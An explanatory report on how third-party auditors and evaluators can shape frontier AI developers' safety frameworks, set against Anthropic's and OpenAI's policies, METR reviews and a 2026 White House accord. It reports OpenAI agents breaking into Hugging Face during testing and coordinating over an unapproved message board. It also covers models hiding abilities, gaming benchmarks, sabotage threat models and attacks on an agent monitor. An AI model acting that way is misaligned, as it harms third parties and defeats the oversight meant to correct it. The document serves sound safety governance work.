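# Outside auditors' input into AI developers' safety frameworks, and the access it requires

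## Safety frameworks and the outsiders who examine them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states in advance which model abilities it would consider dangerous, how it will test for them, and what safeguards they would require. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a safety framework by December 2025.

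Each company wrote its own rules. A third-party auditor is a person or organisation outside the developer that examines its models, documents or practices and reports a judgement. Such an auditor can check whether the company follows its rules, but it is much less settled whether the auditor can also influence what those rules require. That depends first on how these documents work and who has the power to change them.

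### The parts of a framework

METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, identifies nine parts across the twelve documents. The central one is the capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. The others are security for the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy), safeguards on deployed models, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, testing that draws out a model's full ability, the timing of tests, accountability, and procedures for updating the document. Only half of the companies have all nine. Nvidia, which has since promised to hire an external auditor, was one of three companies whose documents had no capability thresholds, so an auditor checking Nvidia's compliance with its document would have had no threshold to compare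 its models against.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how the parts fit together. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower of these if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon. Another threshold covers AI systems with enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge to plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences, most likely inside AI companies.

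The last threshold, for AI that automates research, has the most exact definition. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that plausibly include automation. "Dramatically" means that two years' progress arrives in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the effective scale-up is 3 × 3 = 9 times, and doubling the rate of progress would make it about 9 × 9 = 81 times.

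In July 2026 Anthropic amended the definition to settle a hard case, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so the overall pace stays flat. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the existing trend might well continue rather than accelerate. Someone more worried about how much a company already depends on AI researchers could reasonably define the threshold differently, and testing a model would not resolve that disagreement.

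Tests called evaluations supply the evidence on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy once fixed some of their details, such as the share of computing power to use for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic dropped those specifics in 2024 and now says it cannot give highly specific detail in advance on which evaluations will be decisive. Instead, it publishes a risk report every three to six months that applies the framework to its current models and argues how large the risk is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes about sixty pages to misalignment in high-stakes settings (roughly, models pursuing goals nobody intended). The case rests on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. An outsider has to weigh the evidence for each claim and cannot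 simply use a checklist.

At the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve a set of safeguards it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). They include classifiers that screen for dangerous content, access controls for trusted users who get exemptions, bounties for people who find ways round the defences, and security controls. Anthropic also publishes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry but declines to commit to following them unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a change from the first version. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level.

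### Who writes it and who can change it

Company staff draft the framework. The employee who led Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the push for it had lasted about a year. Much of the thinking therefore came well before the public saw a text.

Anthropic also handles formal amendments internally. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the changes. The amendment rule doesn't include a public comment period or a role for an outside reviewer. OpenAI also makes decisions about safeguards internally. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group within the company recommends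 safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

Anthropic changes its safety framework often. It has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. An auditor who took six months to give advice could have been too late to influence any of those five.

Two entries in Anthropic's version log (2026) show what prompts a revision. In 2024 the company reviewed its first year and found, among other lapses, that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months in the new version, reasoning that short intervals led to rushed testing. An outside compliance check would have caught the missed deadline, but it would not have settled whether three months or six was the right interval. In April 2026, after readers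 pointed out that the research threshold could refer to either a doubling of AI progress or a doubling of researchers' productivity, Anthropic reworded it to mean the former. Outsiders have therefore already prompted a small change to the text by objecting to the published version.

Under the current policy an outsider could have a say at several points:

| Step | Who decides at Anthropic | What an outsider can do |
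|---|---|---|
| Amending the policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves after consulting the Trust | No formal role |
| Drafting a risk report | Internal experts draft; chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve | Comment on the draft, which Anthropic "usually" invites |
| Reviewing a risk report | Anthropic selects reviewers, with the Trust's approval | Publish a critique and recommend ways to reduce risk |
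| Checking compliance | Anthropic commissions a review about once a year | Judge whether the company kept its main procedural commitments |

Anthropic must obtain the published critique only when a report covers models past the research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the report's conclusions. The Trust can also request an external review, public or private. In either case, the reviewer's recommendations concern the risk report. Anthropic may include them in the next version of the policy, but the policy does not require this.

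### The outsiders

METR is the outside organisation with the longest connection to developers' safety frameworks. It is funded mainly by donations and accepts no money from AI companies, although it discloses that they give it significant free use of their models. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and it investigates incidents. METR also prototyped the idea behind the frameworks it now examines, which is to scale safeguards to measured capabilities, and many developers then adopted policies built on it. That work, which came before most of the frameworks existed, is probably the largest influence any outsider has had on them.

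Other evaluators are more specialised. Apollo Research tests mainly for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. SecureBio works on biological risk, including the risk that a model could help someone make a pathogen.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) focuses on what a good audit should include. It led *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. The paper calls for auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information, and proposes four assurance levels to grade how much confidence an audit gives. It places the best current practice in AI at the lowest level.

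Consulting and assurance firms are stronger in audit procedure than in testing AI models. Accountants and certification bodies already examine technology companies' finances and information security against general standards, but detecting whether a model has hidden its abilities during a test takes a different skill, which few people have. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of the most capable models. If six companies look for auditors in the same month, they will have few to choose from.

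Government institutes make up the remaining group. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models in cooperation with developers. The European AI Office, by contrast, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. These bodies and the non-profits also depend on one another. The AI Security Institute partners with METR and funds it, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical help on loss-of-control risks.

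### Testing, auditing and advising

People use "audit" loosely for several kinds of work. For example, an evaluator testing a model against the lower weapons threshold might give the model the problems a novice weapon-maker would face and report how much help it gave. The finding applies only to that model under those conditions.

Someone auditing the organisation would ask other questions, such as whether the company ran the tests when it had promised to, whether a worrying result reached the people who decide on release, and who could have copied the weights. Brundage and colleagues argue for this wider view because risk arises from computing hardware and governance as well as from the AI system, and because a model can do harm inside a company that never releases it. Such an audit may be a compliance review, which checks whether the developer did what its framework requires, or an adequacy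 review, which assesses whether the framework would keep risk acceptably low if the developer followed it. Anthropic's annual outside review is a compliance review, and the policy expressly excludes "substantive outcomes" from it.

Advice on policy concerns the rule itself, such as whether an undergraduate degree is the right threshold, or whether the policy should name specific safeguards or require only a convincing argument. An adviser may be able to answer such questions without access to a model, though test results would help.

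In practice, testing and advice overlap. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes third-party assessment from auditing in general and from regulatory compliance. It says assessors can confirm a developer's work, try independent methods, and supply expertise the developer lacks. One way to confirm the work is to review the test designs. A reviewer might ask whether a "capture the flag" exercise, a kind of hacking contest, measures real attacking ability or only skill at puzzles. If it measures only skill at puzzles, the developer needs a different test, and different models will cross the threshold even though its wording has not changed. The Forum considers such reviews most valuable early, while the developer can still refine the design.

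### From the first framework to the pledges of 2026

METR introduced the concept of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed on 18 December, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU then drew on these voluntary documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices match the Californian and European rules. In July 2026, during testing, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not approved.

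The attack raised demand for outside scrutiny because it came from unreleased OpenAI models, which tests of public products could not have covered, and because OpenAI held most of the evidence about why the models behaved as they did. Calls for disclosure were growing by 24 July, according to Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR wants future investigators to have more access, including the ability to rerun the models involved and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

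On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November Anthropic activated part of its own safety framework, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

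Between those two events, on 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the external auditor's task as assessing whether a company's internal controls work. On 3 December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for those controls in place, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). An auditor hired on time would therefore have at least a month to comment on the standards before they are due, if the company asks.

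## What would make outside input meaningful

Having a month to comment does not guarantee an auditor any effect on what a company writes. The company might ask for comments on a text it has already settled, keep back the test results the auditor would need, or thank the auditor and change nothing. Outside input is meaningful only if four conditions hold:

- Knowledge: the adviser has seen enough evidence to judge the question.
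- Timing: the advice arrives while the developer can still change the decision.
- Reply: the developer must either act on the advice or give its reasons for refusing.
- Visibility: people outside both organisations can see what the adviser recommended and what the developer did about it.

How much an adviser must know depends on the question. Advice on where to set a threshold may need no inside access, but judging whether a test would catch a model that hides its abilities requires access to the test designs, the results and probably the model. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts the evidence a reviewer might see into four tiers: structural (organisation charts, board minutes), procedural (internal reports, approval emails), operational (staff interviews, sitting in on meetings) and technical (evaluation results,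 system logs, the model). It warns that a reviewer who sees only structural evidence may give advice too generic to improve much.

Developers have recently promised outside evaluators more knowledge of their systems. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026 to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said he would grant "employee level" access, but the company's pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

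A developer can make outside input visible without publishing everything. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers part of the August report, explains that Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Without some such disclosure, people tend to assume an outsider did more than it did. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement in which METR had to explain that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots and that nobody should consider it to have audited either model.

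### Being consulted, being answered and having to consent

Outsiders can have three levels of influence over a framework. The weakest is consultation, where the developer hears advice but doesn't have to follow it. The developer often also decides whether to ask for it. For example, G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promises to seek outside expert advice on its capability and safeguard assessments, but only "as deemed appropriate".

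An adviser has more influence if the developer must give a reasoned reply to its recommendations, even though the developer can still refuse them. The reply puts the developer's argument on record, and others can challenge it. If an adviser recommends a lower threshold and the developer answers that its tests can't reliably detect the lower level of ability, outside scientists can ask whether that is true and whether better tests exist. EU law already requires very large online platforms to give reasoned replies to their auditors' recommendations.

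The strongest grade of input is consent, where the text cannot take effect until the outsider agrees. No outsider has this power over Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework. The closest equivalent, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, is the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval of external reviewers, but the board still decides the rules themselves.

For outside input to be meaningful, the company must give a reasoned reply to it, but doesn't need the adviser's consent to proceed. A veto would put an outsider in charge of decisions for which the company remains responsible, and would give the company a strong reason to pick someone agreeable. Even with a veto, an adviser who has never seen the test results would have little basis for deciding whether to approve a framework.

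### Some hard cases

Suppose an auditor reads everything it asks for and recommends a lower threshold a month before the board votes. The company ignores the advice, and a confidentiality agreement stops the auditor from telling anyone. The auditor had enough information and gave its advice in time, but the company never replied and outsiders couldn't see the advice, so this was only consultation. It may even do harm, because the company can truthfully announce that it consulted an independent auditor, and readers will probably assume the auditor was satisfied.

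If the company secretly follows the advice, the auditor has improved the framework, but outsiders can't distinguish this auditor from one the company ignored, and they have no reason to trust the arrangement next time. However, Homewood and colleagues point out that staff and managers may be more open with a reviewer if the findings stay private. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the discussions confidential but publish the final recommendation and the company's answer to it.

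Whether outside input is timely depends on the decision it is meant to inform. If a developer adopts a published critique a year later, the critique came too late for the version it criticised and for any models trained or released under the old rule in the meantime. It was still early for the next version, and Anthropic revises its policy often. Whether the critique counts as input to that later version depends on what the developer records. Outsiders can trace the critique's effect if the developer explains the change and mentions the critique, but they can only guess if it changes the text without explanation.

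Anthropic's April 2026 rewording of its research threshold is a small example of outside input changing a safety framework. Readers spotted an ambiguity in the public text, which took no inside information, and Anthropic recorded the correction in its version log. The only thing missing was an obligation to respond, since Anthropic made the change by choice. It could ignore the next objection, which might be harder to accept.

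A developer could also meet all four conditions on a question that hardly matters. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to work to, including time for the company to fix problems before findings are published. A company can reasonably name its priorities, but an assessor confined to them could not raise a danger the company had overlooked, so advisers need the freedom to propose questions as well as answer them. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

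### Checking compliance and judging adequacy

A company can follow a weak framework perfectly and still be dangerous. It can also break a good framework in ways that don't affect safety, such as finishing some tests three days late. An adequacy review is needed to find out whether the tests are any good, or whether the threshold is so high that a model could do serious harm before reaching it.

Homewood and colleagues, who include researchers from GovAI and METR, consider only voluntary compliance reviews. They expect the main benefit to be that companies keep their promises more often. Employees tend to perform better when they know an audit is coming, and they sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. The results also inform people who cannot otherwise see whether the company is complying, including its own board and its competitors. Some developers define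 acceptable risk partly by what others have already released, so evidence that a rival is keeping its safeguards might make a developer less inclined to drop its own.

Outside review also has considerable drawbacks. Reviewers might leak secrets, and the paper cites a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Reviews take up managers' time and cost money. A reviewer who wants to keep a client may judge it too generously, especially if that client provides much of the reviewer's income. Staff may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, or because a written record that the company knew of a danger could help someone sue it. Homewood and colleagues think companies can manage these problems with methods other industries already use, such as logging which files a reviewer opens, offering anonymous interviews, and hiring a reviewer who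 sells the company nothing else.

The paper sets out six choices a company has to make, with three levels of ambition for each. The "Big Four" are the accounting firms KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm with an AI evaluator | Big Four firm with several specialists |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
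| Method | Grade the framework's wording as it stands | Light set of specific controls | Detailed set of controls |
| Disclosure | Announce that a review took place | Publish the overall result; share a summary privately | Publish a summary; share details privately |
| Response to failures | Delay nothing | Delay some actions until a few key areas comply | Delay some actions until a broader set of key areas complies |
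| Frequency | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Even the comprehensive package falls short on reply and visibility. The company would publish only a summary, and the detailed report, including any planned follow-up actions, could stay private. The company could also select the findings it agrees with when deciding whether to delay a release. This may be realistic for a voluntary scheme that companies have to be persuaded to join, but it means a developer could go through the most demanding review on offer and never explain publicly why it rejected a criticism.

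Compliance reviews can still change what a framework requires, because someone has to make its commitments specific enough to check. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a commitment to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.) That commitment is too vague for a reviewer to check, so the company, or a firm it hires, might translate it into five controls: two named people who monitor the safety case, a procedure for escalating incidents, a system for sorting user feedback, a quarterly review of how harm could come about, and a meeting after each release. Whoever writes that list decides much of what the commitment requires in practice. For example, making the quarterly review annual would let the company comply with one review a year instead of four.

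Homewood and colleagues also suggest that companies require reviewers to flag any commitment too vague to judge, and that companies replace optional wording with conditions. For example, Anthropic wrote in its 2025 policy that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on capabilities and safeguards. It could instead have specified when it must do so. A reviewer whose flags lead to such rewording has influenced the text without a formal role in drafting it.

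The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside work into three functions, by what the assessor adds to the developer's own testing: confirmation of the developer's work, robustness testing with the assessor's own methods, and supplementation, where the assessor provides skills or staff the developer lacks, for instance by designing a specialised test. The Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how these work in practice. If a developer reports that a model falls just short of a threshold for autonomous AI research, an assessor might rerun those tests and find that small changes in the prompts change the score. Another assessor might check the whole argument, from test results to the decision to release, for unstated assumptions. This kind of review works best with plenty of time and repeated exchanges with the developer.

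These functions give assessors different kinds of influence. An assessor who designs a test from scratch helps decide what a threshold means in practice, but will then find it hard to judge that test independently. Robustness testing keeps the assessor more independent, and a surprising result can embarrass a developer into changing its rules. In all three cases, the developer chooses when to involve assessors and how deeply. The Forum wants assessors to make recommendations that can inform the developer's decisions, but its three functions concern evidence about models, and none gives assessors a right to a response from the developer about the framework itself.

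### What developers had promised by 2025

SaferAI, which rates AI developers' risk management, has measured how much of it they put in writing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% if it addresses the criterion moderately, and 100% if it could hardly do better. A commitment worded as "we may" scores lower than one worded as "we will". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

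Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%. Companies differed far more on the criterion for external audit and third-party review:

| Company | Score | What it had promised |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | Annual external audits of compliance, and outside expert advice |
| Anthropic | 75% | Roughly annual outside reviews, limited to procedural compliance |
| OpenAI | 50% | Outside checks of security controls and stress tests of safeguards, but no audit of whether it follows the framework |
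| Cohere | 25% | Outside attempts to break into its systems and defeat its safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | 10% each | Possible use of outside experts, with no commitment to an independent audit |

The table ranks written promises, and Stelling and colleagues say they did not test whether companies keep them or whether the auditors are any good. They also disclose a conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped to write G42's top-ranked framework. SaferAI's involvement is also a good example of outside input, because it has firm views on what a framework should contain. G42 later scored well against criteria that SaferAI had helped to choose, which is roughly what one would expect whether or not the framework is good.

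The high scores were mostly for compliance checks, and scores were much lower on criteria closer to the content of the rules. No company scored above 25% on letting third parties vet or contribute to its evaluation methods, and all twelve scored 0% on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Companies can also drop their commitments. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having external red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" show such teams unredacted versions of its publications.

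Some of these scores are out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. The current version keeps the procedural limit on compliance reviews but also provides for outside reviews of risk reports, so Anthropic would probably score higher on this criterion today.

OpenAI now does more than its 50% score reflects. In November 2026 it began a pilot with the research groups Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, with protocols that cover dispute resolution and publication, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. But OpenAI announced the pilot outside its Preparedness Framework, and Stelling and colleagues count only what a framework contains. The White House accord is also outside the frameworks, so it wouldn't count either. Google, Meta and xAI's parent company have now promised in it to hire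 auditors, which goes well beyond the commitments that scored 10% in their 2025 frameworks, but the promise doesn't give auditors any say over the frameworks' text.

### Is it too early to audit?

All of this assumes that auditors have something definite to examine. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack but writes here in a personal capacity, doubts that they do where the danger is losing control of AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls verification and auditing valuable but thinks that people discussing them are putting the cart before the horse. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

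1. An auditor can verify a claim only if evidence could clearly confirm or refute it.
2. Companies' claims about loss-of-control risk are too general and imprecise for that, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions.
3. The science is immature. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on an alignment benchmark because its training taught it to game the benchmark.
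4. Lasting safety will probably need shared technical standards that apply across the industry and internationally. Nobody can discuss such standards properly without a common understanding of the current risk, what companies are doing about it and how well that works.
5. Therefore outsiders are most needed now to produce evidence, and should publish as much of it as they can.

AI developers' safety claims are largely vague, though Anthropic's are less so. One of the eight claims in its August risk report is that a model is "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned across all its behaviour without the company noticing. Anthropic supports this partly with its experience of earlier models and partly with experiments that used training designed to produce bad behaviour. A reviewer can examine each step of this argument, which is better than a general assurance that a model is safe. But two informed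 people could accept all the evidence and still disagree about whether "very unlikely" is justified. METR, which saw a private version of the report, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that models had crossed a threshold for automated research.

OpenAI has more or less conceded the point about its own claims. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days after Cotra's essay, describes safety cases as "an aspirational north star". OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, but it doubts that the arguments can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

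The requirement that claims be clearly checkable applies less strongly outside loss-of-control risk. Auditors can already establish whether a company followed its own procedures, and security auditors have worked to established standards for years. Cotra's argument is a reason to interpret the results of such audits narrowly, but not to delay them. A company that passes has shown that it follows its procedures, which the public may easily take to mean that its models are safe.

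Cotra's argument mostly supports giving outsiders influence over the rules. If nobody yet knows what a good loss-of-control standard would require, a company's first draft deserves little deference, and people with different evidence and incentives should help to improve it. Cotra expects outside scientists to strike a different balance between safety and speed, because they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less than company employees from going faster. Published evidence would also let competitors copy methods that work, which they struggle to do now because sharing details privately with a rival is legally and socially difficult. And it would let other experts judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to hire a friendly one unnoticed.

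*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post inspired largely by discussions with Cotra and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, separates generating facts from analysing evidence and suggests that the two require quite different skills. This affects whom a developer should hire. If the six companies hire only accounting and consulting firms, which are stronger in procedure than in research, they could keep their pledge to the White House but learn very little about the risk that worries Cotra most.

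Auditing could help produce the precise claims that Cotra finds missing, which is the best reply to her objection. Companies have little reason to write checkable commitments if nobody will check them. If the first auditors had to mark every commitment as kept, broken or impossible to judge, and publish the list, a developer with many commitments marked "impossible to judge" would be under some pressure to rewrite its framework. It could use the auditor's notes to see where to start. Homewood and colleagues anticipated part of this by allowing reviewers to declare that they could not determine compliance.

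This reply works well for badly drafted rules but less well for immature science. An auditor who complains can get "we will test regularly" changed to "we will test every three months", but complaining can't produce a reliable test for hidden misalignment. Auditors who depend on the developer for their fees may also pass vague commitments instead of flagging them, which would leave the weak wording in place with an independent firm's approval. Auditing early is therefore worthwhile only if auditors are free to say that they could not reach a conclusion, and if readers can see when they have said so.

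Cotra's alternative, publishing the evidence, would let outside scientists form their own views, which gives them more visibility than seeing only a company's answer to its auditor. But it would not oblige the company to respond to their conclusions. METR could publish an excellent study showing that a threshold is in the wrong place, and the developer could leave it there without comment. Replying in writing to such findings would take a developer a few days, and this could be required before the science has matured.

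## Consultations, tests and reviews that developers have agreed to

Some developers have voluntarily let outsiders test models before release, commissioned checks on their own compliance and shared risk reports for criticism. These arrangements have led to changes in tests and risk reports that outsiders can trace, but changes to the frameworks themselves are much harder to find.

### Comments on draft frameworks

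The most direct way to influence a framework is to comment on it before the company adopts it. METR shaped the original idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, but public examples are rare. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes five responses to US government consultations between June 2023 and March 2025. None of its entries is a comment on a developer's draft framework. The most likely reason is that the agencies asked the public for comments, whereas a company like Anthropic has no comment period. METR staff may well have commented privately.

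Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy includes a contribution from outsiders, the April 2026 rewording of the research threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, Anthropic staff were estimating in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but the rewording mattered because Anthropic would probably have crossed a threshold based on researchers' productivity some time before October. Anthropic amended the definition again in July, and it is unclear whether anyone outside the company saw that change before it took effect.

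OpenAI rewrote its safety rules between August and November 2026, and outsiders were examining its systems at around the same time. One project was the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In the other, one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. METR published the results in October, including several new vulnerabilities. Both projects gave OpenAI evidence it could use in the new rules, but neither was a consultation on the text, and it is unclear whether OpenAI showed a draft to anyone. The embedded assessments that began in November probably came too late to affect the rules.

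It is even less clear whether outside auditors influenced Google DeepMind's latest Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot, which Google joined along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, that assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies. The pilot could have given Google reasons to revise its framework, but METR's findings have no clear link to the framework's wording.

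### Testing before release

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has invited outsiders to test its models before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that independent laboratories apply their own methods to an early version of a model. For GPT-5, they tested areas including long-running autonomous work, deception, offensive hacking and the planning of laboratory biology. OpenAI also gave a panel of experts a version that would answer any request and asked them to try their own biological scenarios. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice.

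These testers see a model before the public does, but only after OpenAI has trained it and set the thresholds. OpenAI pays those who accept payment, and payment never depends on the results. It summarises their findings in the system card, a document it publishes with each new model. OpenAI says the findings inform its release decisions, but it names no threshold that changed because of them and doesn't promise to answer testers' recommendations.

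OpenAI went further with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. It retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to test whether an attacker could push it to the "High" level in the Preparedness Framework. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing outside reviewers its methods and results and collecting their recommendations. It changed the final retraining procedure in response, and recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it refused the rest. METR, one of the reviewers, published a summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up.

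This comes close to meeting all four conditions for meaningful input, and OpenAI did it with a model it was about to release. The reviewers did not change the definition of "High", but they strengthened the test, which gave them some influence over which models would reach it.

Evaluators usually have less time and less to work with. In September 2026, METR (2026) published a preliminary assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, including a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A company can use such an assessment to decide on a release. But if METR had found in those ten days that the threshold was set at the wrong level, it would have had almost no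 chance of getting Anthropic to change it in time.

### Compliance reviews

Outside compliance reviews happen after the decisions they examine. Anthropic commissions one about once a year and G42 has promised annual audits, but it is unclear whether either company has changed its framework as a result. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in response to lapses that its own staff had found.

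In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a more serious lapse, an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice, and revised an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An annual review could easily miss such a gap, which can open and close between two reviews. Anthropic's reviews are also limited to procedural commitments, so a reviewer might confirm that the right people had approved a safeguard without checking that it was running.

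### METR's review of the 2025 pilot report

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic assessed the risk that its models might carry out sabotage, meaning misaligned actions of their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, describe the exercise as practice for obligations that the company's policy might impose later. They concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Their argument covered nine ways that sabotage could happen, such as planting flaws in code or corrupting the training data of future models. It depended on three general claims:

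- Opus 4 was unreliable on very complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks while doing something complex.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

METR received a draft of Anthropic's report on 20 August and published its findings ten weeks later in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had already released both models, so METR could not affect their release, but the company was still revising the report.

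METR started by asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability relevant to the framework's thresholds and that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions. An evaluator that works with several developers can reuse a practice that helped with one of them. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI when it tested GPT-5, and according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers had made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

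A checklist is only as good as the company's honesty and knowledge of its own models. METR therefore asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. Anthropic called for volunteers, but METR had managed to interview only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is mildly reassuring. METR also asked for more detail on five subjects:

| What METR asked about | How Anthropic responded |
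|---|---|
| How it checked that its monitoring systems were accurate | Shared evidence |
| A "deceptive AI" persona in early versions of the model | Shared evidence |
| How it estimated the growth in effective compute between models | Explained its method in stages; METR could not verify the estimates directly |
| How far training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning | Investigated, corrected its first answer and revised the report |
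| Whether any employee had raised a formal concern about the report or the documents behind it | Said it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage |

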